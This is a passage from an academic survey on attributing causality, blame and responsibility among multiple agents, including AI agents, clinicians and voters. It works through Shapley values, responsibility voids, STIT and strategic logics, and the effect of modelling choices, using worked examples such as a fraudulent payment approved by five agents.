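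All these methods judge agents by results alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a driver who ignores a stop sign and then cannot avoid a crash, which the other driver could have avoided by breaking the speed limit. Judged by results, the other driver deserves more blame, although only the first broke the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore see such scores as complementing rules of conduct, not replacing them.

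### When the agents' policies are uncertain

An investigator usually has to estimate the agents' policies from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that this uncertainty should never raise an agent's blame above what it would be if the policies were known. They call this requirement *Blackstone consistency*, after the English jurist who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. An investigator can satisfy it by calculating an agent's blame under every policy consistent with the records and assigning the lowest result.

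Suppose the log records approvals of the payment from agents 1 to 4 but is missing agent 5's vote. If agent 5 approved, each of the five owes $18,000 under the Shapley value. If it rejected the payment, agents 1 to 4 owe $22,500 each and agent 5 owes nothing. Under the rule, agents 1 to 4 owe $18,000 each and agent 5 owes nothing, so $18,000 of the $90,000 loss is unassigned.

In the simulations, using the best estimate of the policies typically assigned agents too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The Blackstone rule never assigned anyone too much blame, but it assigned less as the uncertainty grew. With marginal contribution, it assigned none even when the estimates were only slightly uncertain.

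The rule protects agents from unfair blame, but it also gives them a reason to keep poor records. If agent 5's developer controls the log, losing the record of the vote saves the developer up to $18,000. The rule therefore needs a separate penalty for missing records.

### What would have happened in one particular run

A gap in average performance doesn't explain a particular loss. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study which acts caused the outcome of a single run, in which each agent may see only part of the situation. To answer this, they need to know what would have happened if an agent had acted differently in that run.

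When chance plays a part, data alone cannot answer that question. Suppose two drugs each save half of the patients who take them, and a patient who took drug A has died. There are several possible accounts of what drug B would have done:

- If the drugs save the same people, the patient would have died anyway.
- If each drug saves exactly the people whom the other fails to save, the patient would have lived.
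- If the two drugs' effects are unrelated, the patient would have had a 50 per cent chance.

The results of even a perfect trial with millions of patients would fit all three accounts, because no patient takes only drug A and only drug B on the same occasion. Statisticians call a counterfactual that data cannot settle *non-identifiable*.

An investigator therefore has to add an assumption. In their experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that changing an act can replace the actual outcome with another only if the change makes the other outcome more likely relative to the actual one. Under this assumption, the patient would have died on drug B too, since the odds are the same. This is a reasonable convention, but a different assumption could lead to a different verdict from the same records.

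### Lowering one's own responsibility

Reactions between agents also create problems for definitions of actual cause. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a man's water and will use the second only if the water is still clean. He poisons it at the first chance, and the man dies. Preventing the death would require changing the assassin's conduct on both occasions. Applying the but-for test to groups of acts therefore gives the odd result that the cause is the poisoning at the first chance together with the absence of poisoning at the second.

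Triantafyllou and colleagues divide a group of acts like this according to what the agent knew. An act belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run, and otherwise it belongs to the contingency. In the imagined run, the assassin would have found clean water instead of poisoned water at his second chance, so his restraint then is only a contingency, and the first poisoning is the cause.

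Their newer definition also differs from the 2015 Halpern–Pearl version. In a variant of the bodyguard story, the bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, so the assassin, who is watching, poisons the wine instead. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim survives. The 2015 version therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, although the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water. Their definition counts only the poisoning, because changing that act alone would have saved the victim.

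Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also has the fault, in this setting, of assigning less responsibility to an assassin who is more determined to kill. The version for agents with several acts divides the number of the agent's own acts in the cause by the total number of acts in the cause and the contingency. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1, while the assassin who was ready to try again has a degree of 1/2, because his second chance adds an act to the contingency.

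To remove this advantage, Triantafyllou and colleagues do not count an agent's own acts as part of the contingency, so both assassins score 1. They also replace the highest score from any one cause with a weighted average across all the causes, so the number of ways an agent could have changed the outcome can affect its score.

This remedy applies only to one agent's own acts. If a different assassin is ready to use the second chance, the first assassin's responsibility is again 1/2. A developer could therefore halve an agent's responsibility by giving its second attempt to a separate agent. Preventing this would require treating agents under common control as a single agent.

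Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how often the definitions disagree in a card game between two teams of two. In each round, the team whose two cards have the higher total wins a prize. They analysed 250 games that the team under study did not win. With six cards per player, that team made 12 choices per game. In at least half of those six-card games, two or more of the choices counted as parts of causes under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl version, even though the player would have had different information in the imagined game. Under the but-for test, three or more such choices counted.

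Reclassifying these choices as contingencies changed the two players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change in any game was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the scoring formula, but typical changes were smaller. The experiment compares the older definitions with one that its authors prefer, so it shows that the choice of definition matters but not which definition is right.

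Finding every actual cause in a long run takes too much computation to be practical. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduces a search method that works within a fixed limit on computation. If the random events behind a run are unknown, the method samples possible ones and averages the resulting responsibility scores. In three card games, it almost always came closer to the exact scores than simpler searches did. But when the records contained too little information about those events, the estimate could be poor even with unlimited computation.

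### Effects that pass through other agents

An act may have a large effect only because of how someone else responds to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2023) considers an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Suppose a different recommendation would have saved the patient. That recommendation might have been better, or it might have been so bad that the clinician would have overridden it with a good one. Changing the recommendation has the same total effect in both cases, but only in the first was the AI's actual recommendation worse than the alternative.

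To measure how much of the effect passes through the clinician, they compare three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds naturally.
2. Everything happens as it actually did.
3. The AI acts as it actually did, but the clinician makes the decisions from version 1.

The difference between the outcomes of versions 3 and 2 is the *agent-specific effect* through the clinician. Data alone cannot determine this effect either. The added assumption is that each variable's possible values can be ranked so that a higher random draw never produces a lower-ranked value. In a test where the true model was known, assuming the wrong ranking could make the estimates much worse.

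In simulated sepsis cases, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked for single changes that would have given a failed treatment at least an 80 per cent chance of success. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, nearly 40 per cent of such changes to the AI's recommendations had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician. The average effect through the clinician fell to zero when the clinician always followed the AI. An older measure, which follows causal paths instead of agents, was still positive in that case, even though a clinician who never overrides the AI cannot be the source of the improvement.

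Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the total effect of an action into the part that comes through agents' later decisions and the part that comes through changes in their environment. In one simulated case, a clinician followed an AI's advice at step 10 and the treatment failed. Overriding the advice would have given an 82 per cent chance of success. Of this, 37.4 percentage points came from the different decisions that the clinician and the AI would have made afterwards, and 44.6 from the change in the patient's condition. The method then uses the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI.

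The parts add up because the method first measures the effect of the later decisions, and then how much the change in the patient's condition adds. The percentages could be different if we measured the effect of the patient's condition first, since a later decision may help only a patient who is already recovering.

### Using blame to train language models

Developers may also want to use credit and blame to train the agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theoretical design for doing this with teams of language models and leaves testing to later work.

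When a team succeeds, the method divides its score among the agents using the Shapley value. To estimate how the team would have done without an agent, it replays the run up to that agent's first turn, substitutes a baseline, such as doing nothing, and lets the remaining agents produce new messages. A judge, which may be another language model, labels each message by whether it advanced its sender's overall contribution. These labels determine how much of the agent's credit goes to each message. For example, if an agent with a credit of 0.3 sent three messages labelled helpful, neutral and unhelpful, they might receive 0.175, 0.1 and 0.025.

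When a team fails, there is no score to divide, so the method looks for the first message that put the run off course and trains the agent to prefer a better alternative. Later messages that try to repair the damage can still earn credit. To save time, it uses a binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the run where the error could be. But if agents make an error, repair it and then make another, this search may find the later error and miss the first.

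Yang and colleagues argue that Shapley credit encourages cooperation, because duplicating a teammate's work earns almost nothing. But Shapley credit has a weakness similar to the one in the two-agent proof. Suppose a planner and a database agent together score 0.8. The planner scores 0.6 when a baseline replaces the database agent, and the database agent scores 0 without the planner. The planner's Shapley value is the average of 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.7.

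Now the planner learns to write plans that suit its actual teammate. The team's score rises to 0.9, but the planner's score with the baseline drops to 0.2. Its Shapley value falls to 0.55, so training on this credit would discourage a change that helped the team. Training on its marginal contribution to the full team, which rises from 0.8 to 0.9, would encourage the change. But the two agents' marginal contributions would no longer add up to the team's score.

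## Who could have prevented the harm, and can it be nobody?

Most of the methods so far start from what the agents did and examine how the outcome would have changed if one or a few of them had acted differently. Logicians have often asked the stricter question of what an agent could have guaranteed no matter what everyone else did. Sometimes no member of a group could have prevented a harm that the group brought about, and philosophers call this a *responsibility void* or *responsibility gap*.

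### Two formulas

*STIT logic* takes its name from the phrase "seeing to it that". Its basic formula is

[a stit] φ

which we read as "agent a sees to it that φ". It is true if a's actual choice guarantees φ whatever the other agents choose. (Some versions also require that φ was not already bound to happen.) Let φ be the release of the fraudulent payment, which all five agents approved. The formula is false for agent 1, because four rejections would have stopped the payment despite its approval. It is true for agents 1, 2 and 3 as a group, because three approvals are enough.

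Strategic logics describe what agents are able to do, whether or not they do it. In alternating-time temporal logic, which founded this family, the formula

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ γ

means that coalition C can enforce γ, as *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) explains. In other words, the members have a *strategy*, a plan for what each of them does in every situation, that makes γ true whatever anyone else does. If γ is "the payment never goes out", the formula is true for any three agents, since three rejections leave at most two approvals. It is false for any one or two.

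Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, base their definition of blame on this idea. Their formula B_C φ, "coalition C is blamable for φ", is true if φ happened but C had a strategy to prevent it. The definition rests on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise, a principle the philosopher Harry Frankfurt criticised in 1969.

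### Bringing about, allowing and being able to prevent

With these tools we can separate three relations between an agent and a harm:

- An agent *brings about* a harm if its act guarantees the harm whatever the others do.
- It *allows* a harm if its act does not guarantee the harm, but another act would have avoided it, given what the others actually did.
- It *had a strategy to prevent* the harm if some act open to it would have avoided the harm whatever the others did.

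Naumov and Tao use the example of a 2018 shooting in California in which a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin. Police arrested the girl's grandfather, who had a felony conviction and was not allowed to have a gun. On their account, he brought about a breach of the gun law, because having the gun guaranteed that the law was broken. He did not bring about the death, but he is blamable for it because he could have prevented it by locking the gun away.

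Sometimes no single party could have prevented a harm. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe US states where a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose both refuse, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. Each refusal guaranteed the execution, so each party brought it about. But neither could have prevented it alone, because the other's refusal was enough.

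In a later paper, *Two forms of responsibility in strategic games*, Naumov and Tao prove that we can define being blamable in terms of seeing to it, but not the other way round. Roughly, an agent is blamable for a harm if the harm happened and the agent could have seen to it that it did not.

The next table applies the definitions to the payment and lists the smallest groups that meet each one.

| Vote | Guaranteed the release | Could have prevented it whatever the others did | Could have prevented it, given the others' votes |
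|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 10 sets of three approving agents | 10 sets of any three agents | 10 sets of three approving agents |
| 4–1 | 4 sets of three approving agents | 10 sets of any three agents | 6 pairs of approving agents |
| 3–2 | 1 set of three approving agents | 10 sets of any three agents | 3 single approving agents |

The third column never changes, because it depends on what the agents could have done, not how they voted. After a 3–2 vote, agents 1, 4 and 5 are blamable as a group even if agents 4 and 5 rejected the payment. Naumov and Tao make this an axiom called Fairness, which says that a coalition that is blamable for an outcome on one occasion is blamable whenever that outcome occurs. An investigator can therefore use the formula to find out who had the power to stop the payment, but also needs the votes to find out who failed to use that power.

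No single agent appears in the third column even after a 3–2 vote, although each of the three approvals passes the but-for test. Given how the others voted, a rejection by agent 1 would have stopped the payment. But when agent 1 voted, nothing ensured that agents 4 and 5 would reject.

### Duties before the event, judgments after it

When a firm sets up its agents, it wants to know who will have the power to stop a fraudulent payment, so that it can give them the task. After a loss, it wants to know who could have stopped that particular payment. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, separate these questions with a game tree, which shows every possible sequence of choices:

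- A coalition has *forward responsibility* if, at the start, it has a strategy that is certain to avoid the harm.
- It has *strategic backward responsibility* for a harm that happened if, at some point in the actual events, it still had such a strategy given what its members knew.
- It has *causal backward responsibility* if different choices by its members would have avoided the harm, given the strategies that the others were following. The members need not have known this.

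In every case, a responsible coalition must have no unnecessary members. To get individual shares of responsibility, Baier and colleagues give a coalition the value 1 if it contains a responsible coalition and 0 otherwise, then compute each agent's Shapley value.

In one of their examples, three people need first aid after a car accident, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each can help one victim, and at least one victim dies.

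| Case | Type of responsibility | Bystander 1 | Bystander 2 | Bystander 3 | Bystander 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone arrives | Forward | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only 1 and 3 help | Strategic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only 1 helps, and the others never would | Causal | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only 1 helps, but 4 would have if 3 had | Causal | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

In the second case, bystander 4 knows that nobody else is coming, whereas bystander 2 could hope that the next two people would help. That explains the shares, but bystander 2's share is low for someone who also walked past a person in need. When people act in turn, strategic responsibility tends to fall on whoever has the last chance to prevent the harm.

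For the payment, forward and strategic responsibility give all five agents 1/5 each, including any that rejected it. Causal responsibility gives equal shares to the agents that approved it and nothing to the others, just as the Shapley value did when it divided the loss. (For a candidate who loses an election by 7 votes to 4, Baier and colleagues give each of the seven opposing voters a causal share of 1/4. This seems to be a slip, since seven equal shares that add up to 1 must be 1/7 each.)

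Baier and colleagues also depart from Halpern and Pearl on pre-emption. They hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible for the broken bottle even though her stone arrived first. Halpern's 2015 definition singles out Suzy by holding fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit. Baier and colleagues object that this fact is not anyone's choice. They compare the children to two assassins who shoot at the same moment, both of whom we would hold responsible whichever bullet arrived first. The comparison is persuasive about blame but not about causation, since only one bullet killed the victim.

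Their definition does better in the case where an assassin poisons a man's coffee only because a bodyguard has already added an antidote. Unlike the Halpern–Pearl versions, it gives the bodyguard no causal responsibility for the man's survival, because the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee if the bodyguard had not added the antidote.

### Knowing how to prevent a harm

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defines the responsibility of individuals and groups in terms of what they know as well as what they can do. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows why knowledge matters with an example in which Alice hides one long and one short straw in her hand, and Bob draws the long one. He could have drawn the short one, but it would be absurd to blame him, since he could not tell which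 was which.

The usual solution is to count only strategies that prescribe the same act in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. Bob has no such strategy for getting the short straw, because "take the left one" works only if Alice has put the short straw on the left.

This excuses people who did not know how to prevent a harm, but not always those who did not realise there was a harm to prevent. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have no access to the data that would expose a fraud. They cannot tell fraudulent payments from honest ones, but they could have stopped the fraud by rejecting every payment. Formally, this counts as a strategy they could have known, even though it would have shut down the firm's payments. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness allows for such drawbacks, but these logics do not.

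### When is nobody responsible?

After the 5–0 vote, no single agent could have prevented the release, but any three together could have. If agents are responsible only when they had an individual strategy to prevent the harm, then nobody is responsible, which is called a responsibility void. Baier and colleagues avoid this by first assigning responsibility to groups and then dividing it among individual agents. In their theory, everyone's share is zero only if the harm was impossible or if even all the agents together could not have guaranteed avoiding it.

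Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, make individuals responsible directly, under a weaker requirement. A person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
2. The person's act was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test.
3. The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

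Suppose five clerks vote on the payment instead of five software agents. After a 5–0 vote, every approval is a NESS cause, and any clerk could have avoided contributing by rejecting the payment. So all five clerks are responsible, although none of them could have stopped the payment alone. There is no responsibility void because the third condition requires only that each clerk had a way to avoid contributing to the harm. Software agents would presumably fail the first condition.

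Under these conditions, a void can still arise in several ways:

- *Coordination*: two friends agree to meet but forget to say at which of two places. They guess differently, and neither had an option that was less likely to go wrong.
- *False but justified beliefs*: each clerk has good reason to be certain that the other four will reject the payment, so each thinks that approving it is harmless.
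- *Moral rules*: the only alternative that would have helped was morally forbidden.

The last kind is the subject of a long dispute. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, describe a hiring committee that invites a candidate if a majority thinks she meets each of three requirements: being good at research, being good at teaching and being willing to do her administrative work. Each of the three members thinks she fails a different requirement, but the committee invites her because every requirement passes by two votes to one.

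The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that no member is responsible for such a decision. Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have voted against her on all three criteria, so a responsibility void arises only if insincere voting is not allowed. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that if it is allowed, this procedure never produces a void, and neither does any similar procedure in which a favourable opinion on a given criterion always pushes the decision the same way. They also show that some other procedures can produce voids even when members may vote insincerely.

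Braham and van Hees had earlier argued that voids are rare in committees, but they are more worried about other settings. They cite an account of sharecropping in India in which a failure to coordinate helps to keep people poor. They also prove that ruling out voids means allowing responsibility to be *fragmented*, with different people responsible for different features of one outcome. Suppose a hiring committee's votes are tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's casting vote goes to Ben. Ben and Alice are theorists, and Charlie is not. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a theorist but not for the hiring of a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

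They prove that a procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation must have a *dictator*, someone who can force any outcome. They would rather accept fragmentation than voids or a dictator. The theorem does not show how often voids or fragmentation would occur, because a procedure counts as having them if even one possible combination of choices leads to either.

### Procedures that avoid voids

Naumov and several co-authors keep the stricter requirement that a responsible agent must have had a strategy to prevent the harm. Voids are much more common under this requirement, and the researchers study how to design procedures without them.

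A simple idea is to have agents act in turn and see what earlier agents did. Suppose the payment agents vote in order from 1 to 5. Sixteen sequences of votes release the payment. In six of them, the third approval comes from agent 5, which could have prevented the release by rejecting. In the other ten, including the 5–0 vote, no agent had a sure way to prevent it. For instance, if agent 3 had rejected instead of casting the third approval, agents 4 and 5 could still have approved. Jiang and Naumov show that taking turns does not eliminate the void in the clemency case. If the board supports clemency and the governor then refuses, the governor is responsible, having had the power to save the prisoner. But if the board refuses first, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, and the board could not have saved him on its own.

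Naumov and Tao study procedures that have two possible outcomes and let everyone see all earlier moves. In these procedures, every outcome has someone responsible for it if and only if every possible course of events passes through a point where one agent could guarantee either outcome. They call this an *elected dictatorship*, because earlier choices may determine who holds the power. For example, a dean might hand an unpopular decision to a committee that decides by secret majority vote. No committee member can settle the vote alone, but the dean remains responsible because the dean could have decided either way.

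The condition covers both releasing a fraudulent payment and blocking an honest one. If a single rejection could stop a payment, every agent that approved a fraudulent one could have prevented its release. But if the agents wrongly blocked an honest payment, none of them could have guaranteed its release, so there would be a void for that mistake instead. A human reviewer with the power to release or block any payment after the vote would remove both voids. However, the theorem concerns only formal power, and a reviewer with thousands of payments a day may have little chance to use it well.

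Another response is to ask who is responsible for the void itself. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews because the committee's chair never assigned it. No reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for this void. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility and define higher orders in the same way. If n agents each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at order n or below.

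When the five agents approve the payment in turn, nobody is responsible at the first or second order, but agents 1, 2 and 3 are all responsible at the third. Any of them could have rejected the payment, which would have ensured that someone was responsible at a lower order if it was still released. Under this method someone is always responsible at some order, but third-order responsibility is so remote from the loss that it seems a weak basis for blame.

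Mohsen and Naumov (2026) vary who controls which decisions in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. In their example, three factories stand between three lakes, and each must dump its waste into one of the two lakes next to it. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. If the factories choose simultaneously, none can guarantee that all the fish survive. Having them choose in turn removes only some of the cases in which nobody is responsible. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always send their waste to the two lakes the first factory did not use, so it is responsible whenever fish die. If one company instead controls the first and second factories, there are still cases in which nobody is responsible.

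They then require at least k agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome, so that the only safeguard is not a single agent that may be faulty. They prove that if any division of control achieves this, some division among just k agents does too. Again, the guarantee covers only the agents' power to prevent harm, and two agents that run the same model may both fail to use that power for the same reason.

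### Two vehicles on an icy junction

An agent may do its best to prevent a harm and still fail. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving vehicles approaching a junction in snow. If neither brakes, they are certain to crash. Vehicle 1 has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop when it brakes, and vehicle 2 has a 0.6 chance. They crash only if neither stops.

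Suppose neither vehicle brakes. Mu and Najib find each vehicle's share of responsibility by calculating how likely a crash would have been if some vehicles had acted as they did and the rest had done their best to avoid it.

| Vehicles that act as they did | What the rest do | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | – | 1 |
| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 1 brakes | 0.2 |
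| Neither | Both brake | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |

They use these figures as the values of the coalitions and take the Shapley value. With two agents, that is the average of what a vehicle adds when it joins first and when it joins second:

- Vehicle 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Vehicle 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 belongs to neither vehicle, because the risk would have been that high even if both had braked, and no other combination of choices would have lowered it further. This differs from the void in the 5–0 vote, where the payment agents could have prevented the loss if enough of them had acted together.

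Vehicle 1 gets the larger share because its braking would have reduced the risk more. This looks like a penalty for having better brakes. We can test that by improving vehicle 2's brakes and keeping everything else the same, including the fact that neither vehicle brakes.

| Chance that vehicle 2 fails to stop if it brakes | Vehicle 1's share | Vehicle 2's share | Left to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
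| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

Vehicle 2's share rises from 0.24 to 0.60 even though it behaves no worse. But the method penalises a vehicle only for ability it doesn't use. A vehicle that brakes gets a share of zero however good its brakes are, so if both brake and still collide, both get zero. This seems right for judging a decision at the junction, since failing to brake is worse when braking would probably have worked.

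It is less suitable for deciding what a manufacturer owes. A manufacturer that expected its vehicles to make mistakes at junctions could lower their shares by fitting poor tyres. We can prevent this by modelling the choice of tyres as an earlier decision. If vehicle 2's maker could have fitted tyres that cut the chance of failure to 0.2, vehicle 2's share for not braking is 0.48 whichever tyres it has.

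Mu and Najib also let agents consider responsibility when planning. Each agent subtracts a multiple of its expected share of the responsibility from its reward, so a vehicle weighs a quicker journey against responsibility for a crash.

### What a computer can check

Because these definitions are formal, software can check a design for voids before anyone uses it. How long this takes depends largely on what the agents can see. With complete information, a program can check a formula of alternating-time temporal logic in time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, according to *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016). But with incomplete information, finding out whether a player has a winning strategy can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the game, even in simple two-player games, according to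 a proof cited in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020).

The amount of computation needed also depends on how we describe the procedure. A tree that lists every possible sequence of votes has 32 endings for five voters and more than a million billion for fifty. The rule "release if a majority approves" stays short however many voters there are.

| Question | Description of the procedure | Cost |
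|---|---|---|
| Is this coalition responsible? (Baier and colleagues) | Full game tree | Polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size |
| Does this individual have a share above zero? (Baier and colleagues) | Full game tree | In NP, so a program can check a proposed proof quickly but may struggle to find one |
| How can we divide control so that k agents are always responsible? (Mohsen and Naumov) | Full graph of decisions | Polynomial time |
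| What is an agent's share when chance plays a part? (Mu and Najib) | Full model with probabilities | Polynomial memory, though possibly exponential time |
| Can more than one agent be responsible for the same harm? (Jiang and Naumov) | Short logical formula | Probably harder than NP |
| Can nobody be responsible? (Jiang and Naumov) | Short logical formula | Probably harder still |

The last question is so hard because it combines several layers of "for every" and "there is". To prove that a procedure has no voids, a program must show that for every harmful sequence of choices, there is an act by some agent that would have avoided the harm for every later choice by the others. Each further order of responsibility adds two more layers. A program can try every case for five payment agents, but no known method is fast in general for a large system described by a short rule.

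Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) extend these logics to risk in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*. They combine probability, time, knowledge and strategic power in a single logic for group responsibility, and prove that a program can efficiently check whether a formula in this logic holds in a given model.

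## How much do the modeller's choices decide?

Two investigators can agree on every recorded fact about the fraudulent payment, use the same definition of cause, and still reach different verdicts. They may have put different variables in their models or divided the system into agents differently. They may also disagree about what was normal, or about what would have counted as harm.

### Which variables to include

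In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) hold that once someone has chosen a suitable set of variables, there is an objectively correct set of equations connecting them. Much then depends on which sets are suitable. Some are unsuitable because no well-defined equations connect their variables. For example, a model of the payment should not have separate variables for "at least three agents approved" and "at least two agents approved", because no intervention could make the first true and the second false.

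A model also needs enough variables. The simplest model of Suzy and Billy's rocks had too few to show whose rock arrived first. Halpern and Hitchcock's *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests that we have a strong reason to accept a model once adding more variables stops changing the verdict. Most additions should leave the verdict unchanged. For example, a variable for "Suzy's rock is in the air" only adds a link to an existing chain. The variables for whose rock hits did change the verdict, because they added a new path by which Suzy's rock could stop Billy's from hitting.

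The verdict may never settle, however. Suppose the firm's office has mains power and a backup generator on standby when the payment goes out.

1. A model has variables only for the generator and the release. The payment goes out whether or not the generator is ready, so the generator is not a cause.
2. We add a variable for the mains power, which was on. The payment now fails only if the mains are off and the generator is not ready. Under the contingency that the mains are off, the release depends on the generator, so the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition counts it as a cause.
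3. We add a variable for "the generator supplies the power", which was false. The generator is again not a cause, for the same reason that Billy's throw is not.

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that there can be an endless series of causal models, each agreeing with the one before it about everything they both describe, in which the verdict on causation changes at every step.

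Halpern finds this "somewhat disconcerting" but not a problem in practice, because most overlooked details would matter only in very unusual circumstances. If it is abnormal for the added variables to differ from their actual values, adding them can never turn a single event that is not a cause into one. This assumption is reasonable for the mains power, which is normally on, but much less so for a fraud check that someone had switched off, because we would have to treat a working fraud check as abnormal.

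### Identical equations

Even with well-chosen variables, two cases can have the same equations and actual values but seem to call for different verdicts. The unneeded antidote and the two simultaneous rocks are one such pair. Another is pre-emption and the case in which someone poisons a drink only because it already contains an antidote. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version of the poisoning case, one bodyguard adds the antidote and another adds the poison so that they appear to have foiled a poisoning.

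| | Variable X | Variable Y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment with a backup agent | Agent 3 approves (1) | Agent 4 approves (0) | The payment goes out (1) |
| Two bodyguards | The antidote is in the drink (1) | The drink is free of poison (0) | The victim survives (1) |

In both cases, Y is 1 exactly when X is 0, and the outcome happens if either is 1. Intuitively, agent 3's approval is a cause of the release. But most people deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive, since there would have been no poison without the antidote.

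Suppose a homeowner goes away in hot weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and the flowers die. Either cooler weather or watering would have saved them. Some philosophers say that only the weather caused the flowers to die, while others say that the neighbour's failure to water them did too. Both groups accept the same equations, so they cannot use them to resolve the disagreement. The same dispute might arise over a human reviewer who could have blocked the fraudulent payment but never looked at it.

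### What counts as one agent

The Shapley value depends on how many agents the modeller lists. After a 3–2 vote, the payment needed all three approvals, so each approving agent's share is 1/3. Suppose agent 1 consists of a planner and an executor, and approves only if both do their part. If we list them separately, the payment needed four contributions, and each of the four contributors has a share of 1/4. The planner and executor together then have a share of 1/2, up from 1/3, although the system has not changed.

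Splitting an agent does not always raise its share.

| Case | Agent 1's share as one agent | Combined share of its two parts | Share of each other approving agent after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 vote | 1/3 ($30,000) | 1/2 ($45,000) | 1/4 ($22,500) |
| 4–1 vote | 1/4 ($22,500) | 3/10 ($27,000) | 7/30 ($21,000) |
| 5–0 vote | 1/5 ($18,000) | 1/5 ($18,000) | 1/5 ($18,000) |
| 5–0 vote, if one approval were enough | 1/5 ($18,000) | 1/15 ($6,000) | 7/30 ($21,000) |

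When the harm needs every contribution, an agent split into two parts receives two shares instead of one. When any one agent is enough, splitting agent 1 lowers its share, because it joins the coalition only once both its parts have joined, and by then another agent has usually released the payment. A developer who knew the voting rule could therefore lower its bill by choosing whether to describe its software as one agent or two. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility avoids this fault here. It does not divide a fixed total, so the planner and the executor each score the same as agent 1 did.

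The opposite question arises when several agents are copies of one AI model. Suppose all five agents approve the payment, and some run the same model. We can give each agent a share and add up the shares for each model, or treat all copies of a model as a single agent.

| Models behind the five agents | Shares if each copy is an agent | Shares if each model is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model A runs all five | A: 1 | A: 1 |
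| A runs three, B runs two | A: 3/5, B: 2/5 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| A runs two, B runs two, C runs one | A: 2/5, B: 2/5, C: 1/5 | 1/3 each |

If A runs three agents, it can release a payment without B, and B cannot release one without A. B's developer would therefore owe nothing if each model counts as one agent, but $36,000 if each copy counts separately. If A runs all five agents, its share is 1 either way, but the causal verdict still depends on how agents are counted. After a 5–0 vote, no single copy's approval passes the but-for test, whereas the approval of the model as a whole does.

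The best way to count depends on which interventions are possible. If a flaw in the AI model made every copy approve the payment, correcting it would have changed all the votes, so the causal model needs a variable for that flaw. If the copies had different instructions and documents, one could have rejected the payment while the rest approved it, so they need separate variables. An investigator can test this by rerunning the copies on similar payments and checking whether they make the same mistakes. One structural-equation model can include both the flaw and the separate votes. But when the aim is to divide a payment among firms, it makes more sense to count the firms than the copies they run.

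### What counts as normal

To deal with identical equations, Halpern and Hitchcock develop Halpern's earlier proposal to disregard contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened. They use "normal" broadly, to cover what usually happens as well as what morality, law, a firm's policy or a machine's proper working requires. Their method has four steps:

1. Treat each possible combination of values for the model's variables as a *world*.
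2. Rank the worlds by how normal they are, leaving two worlds unranked if neither is clearly more normal.
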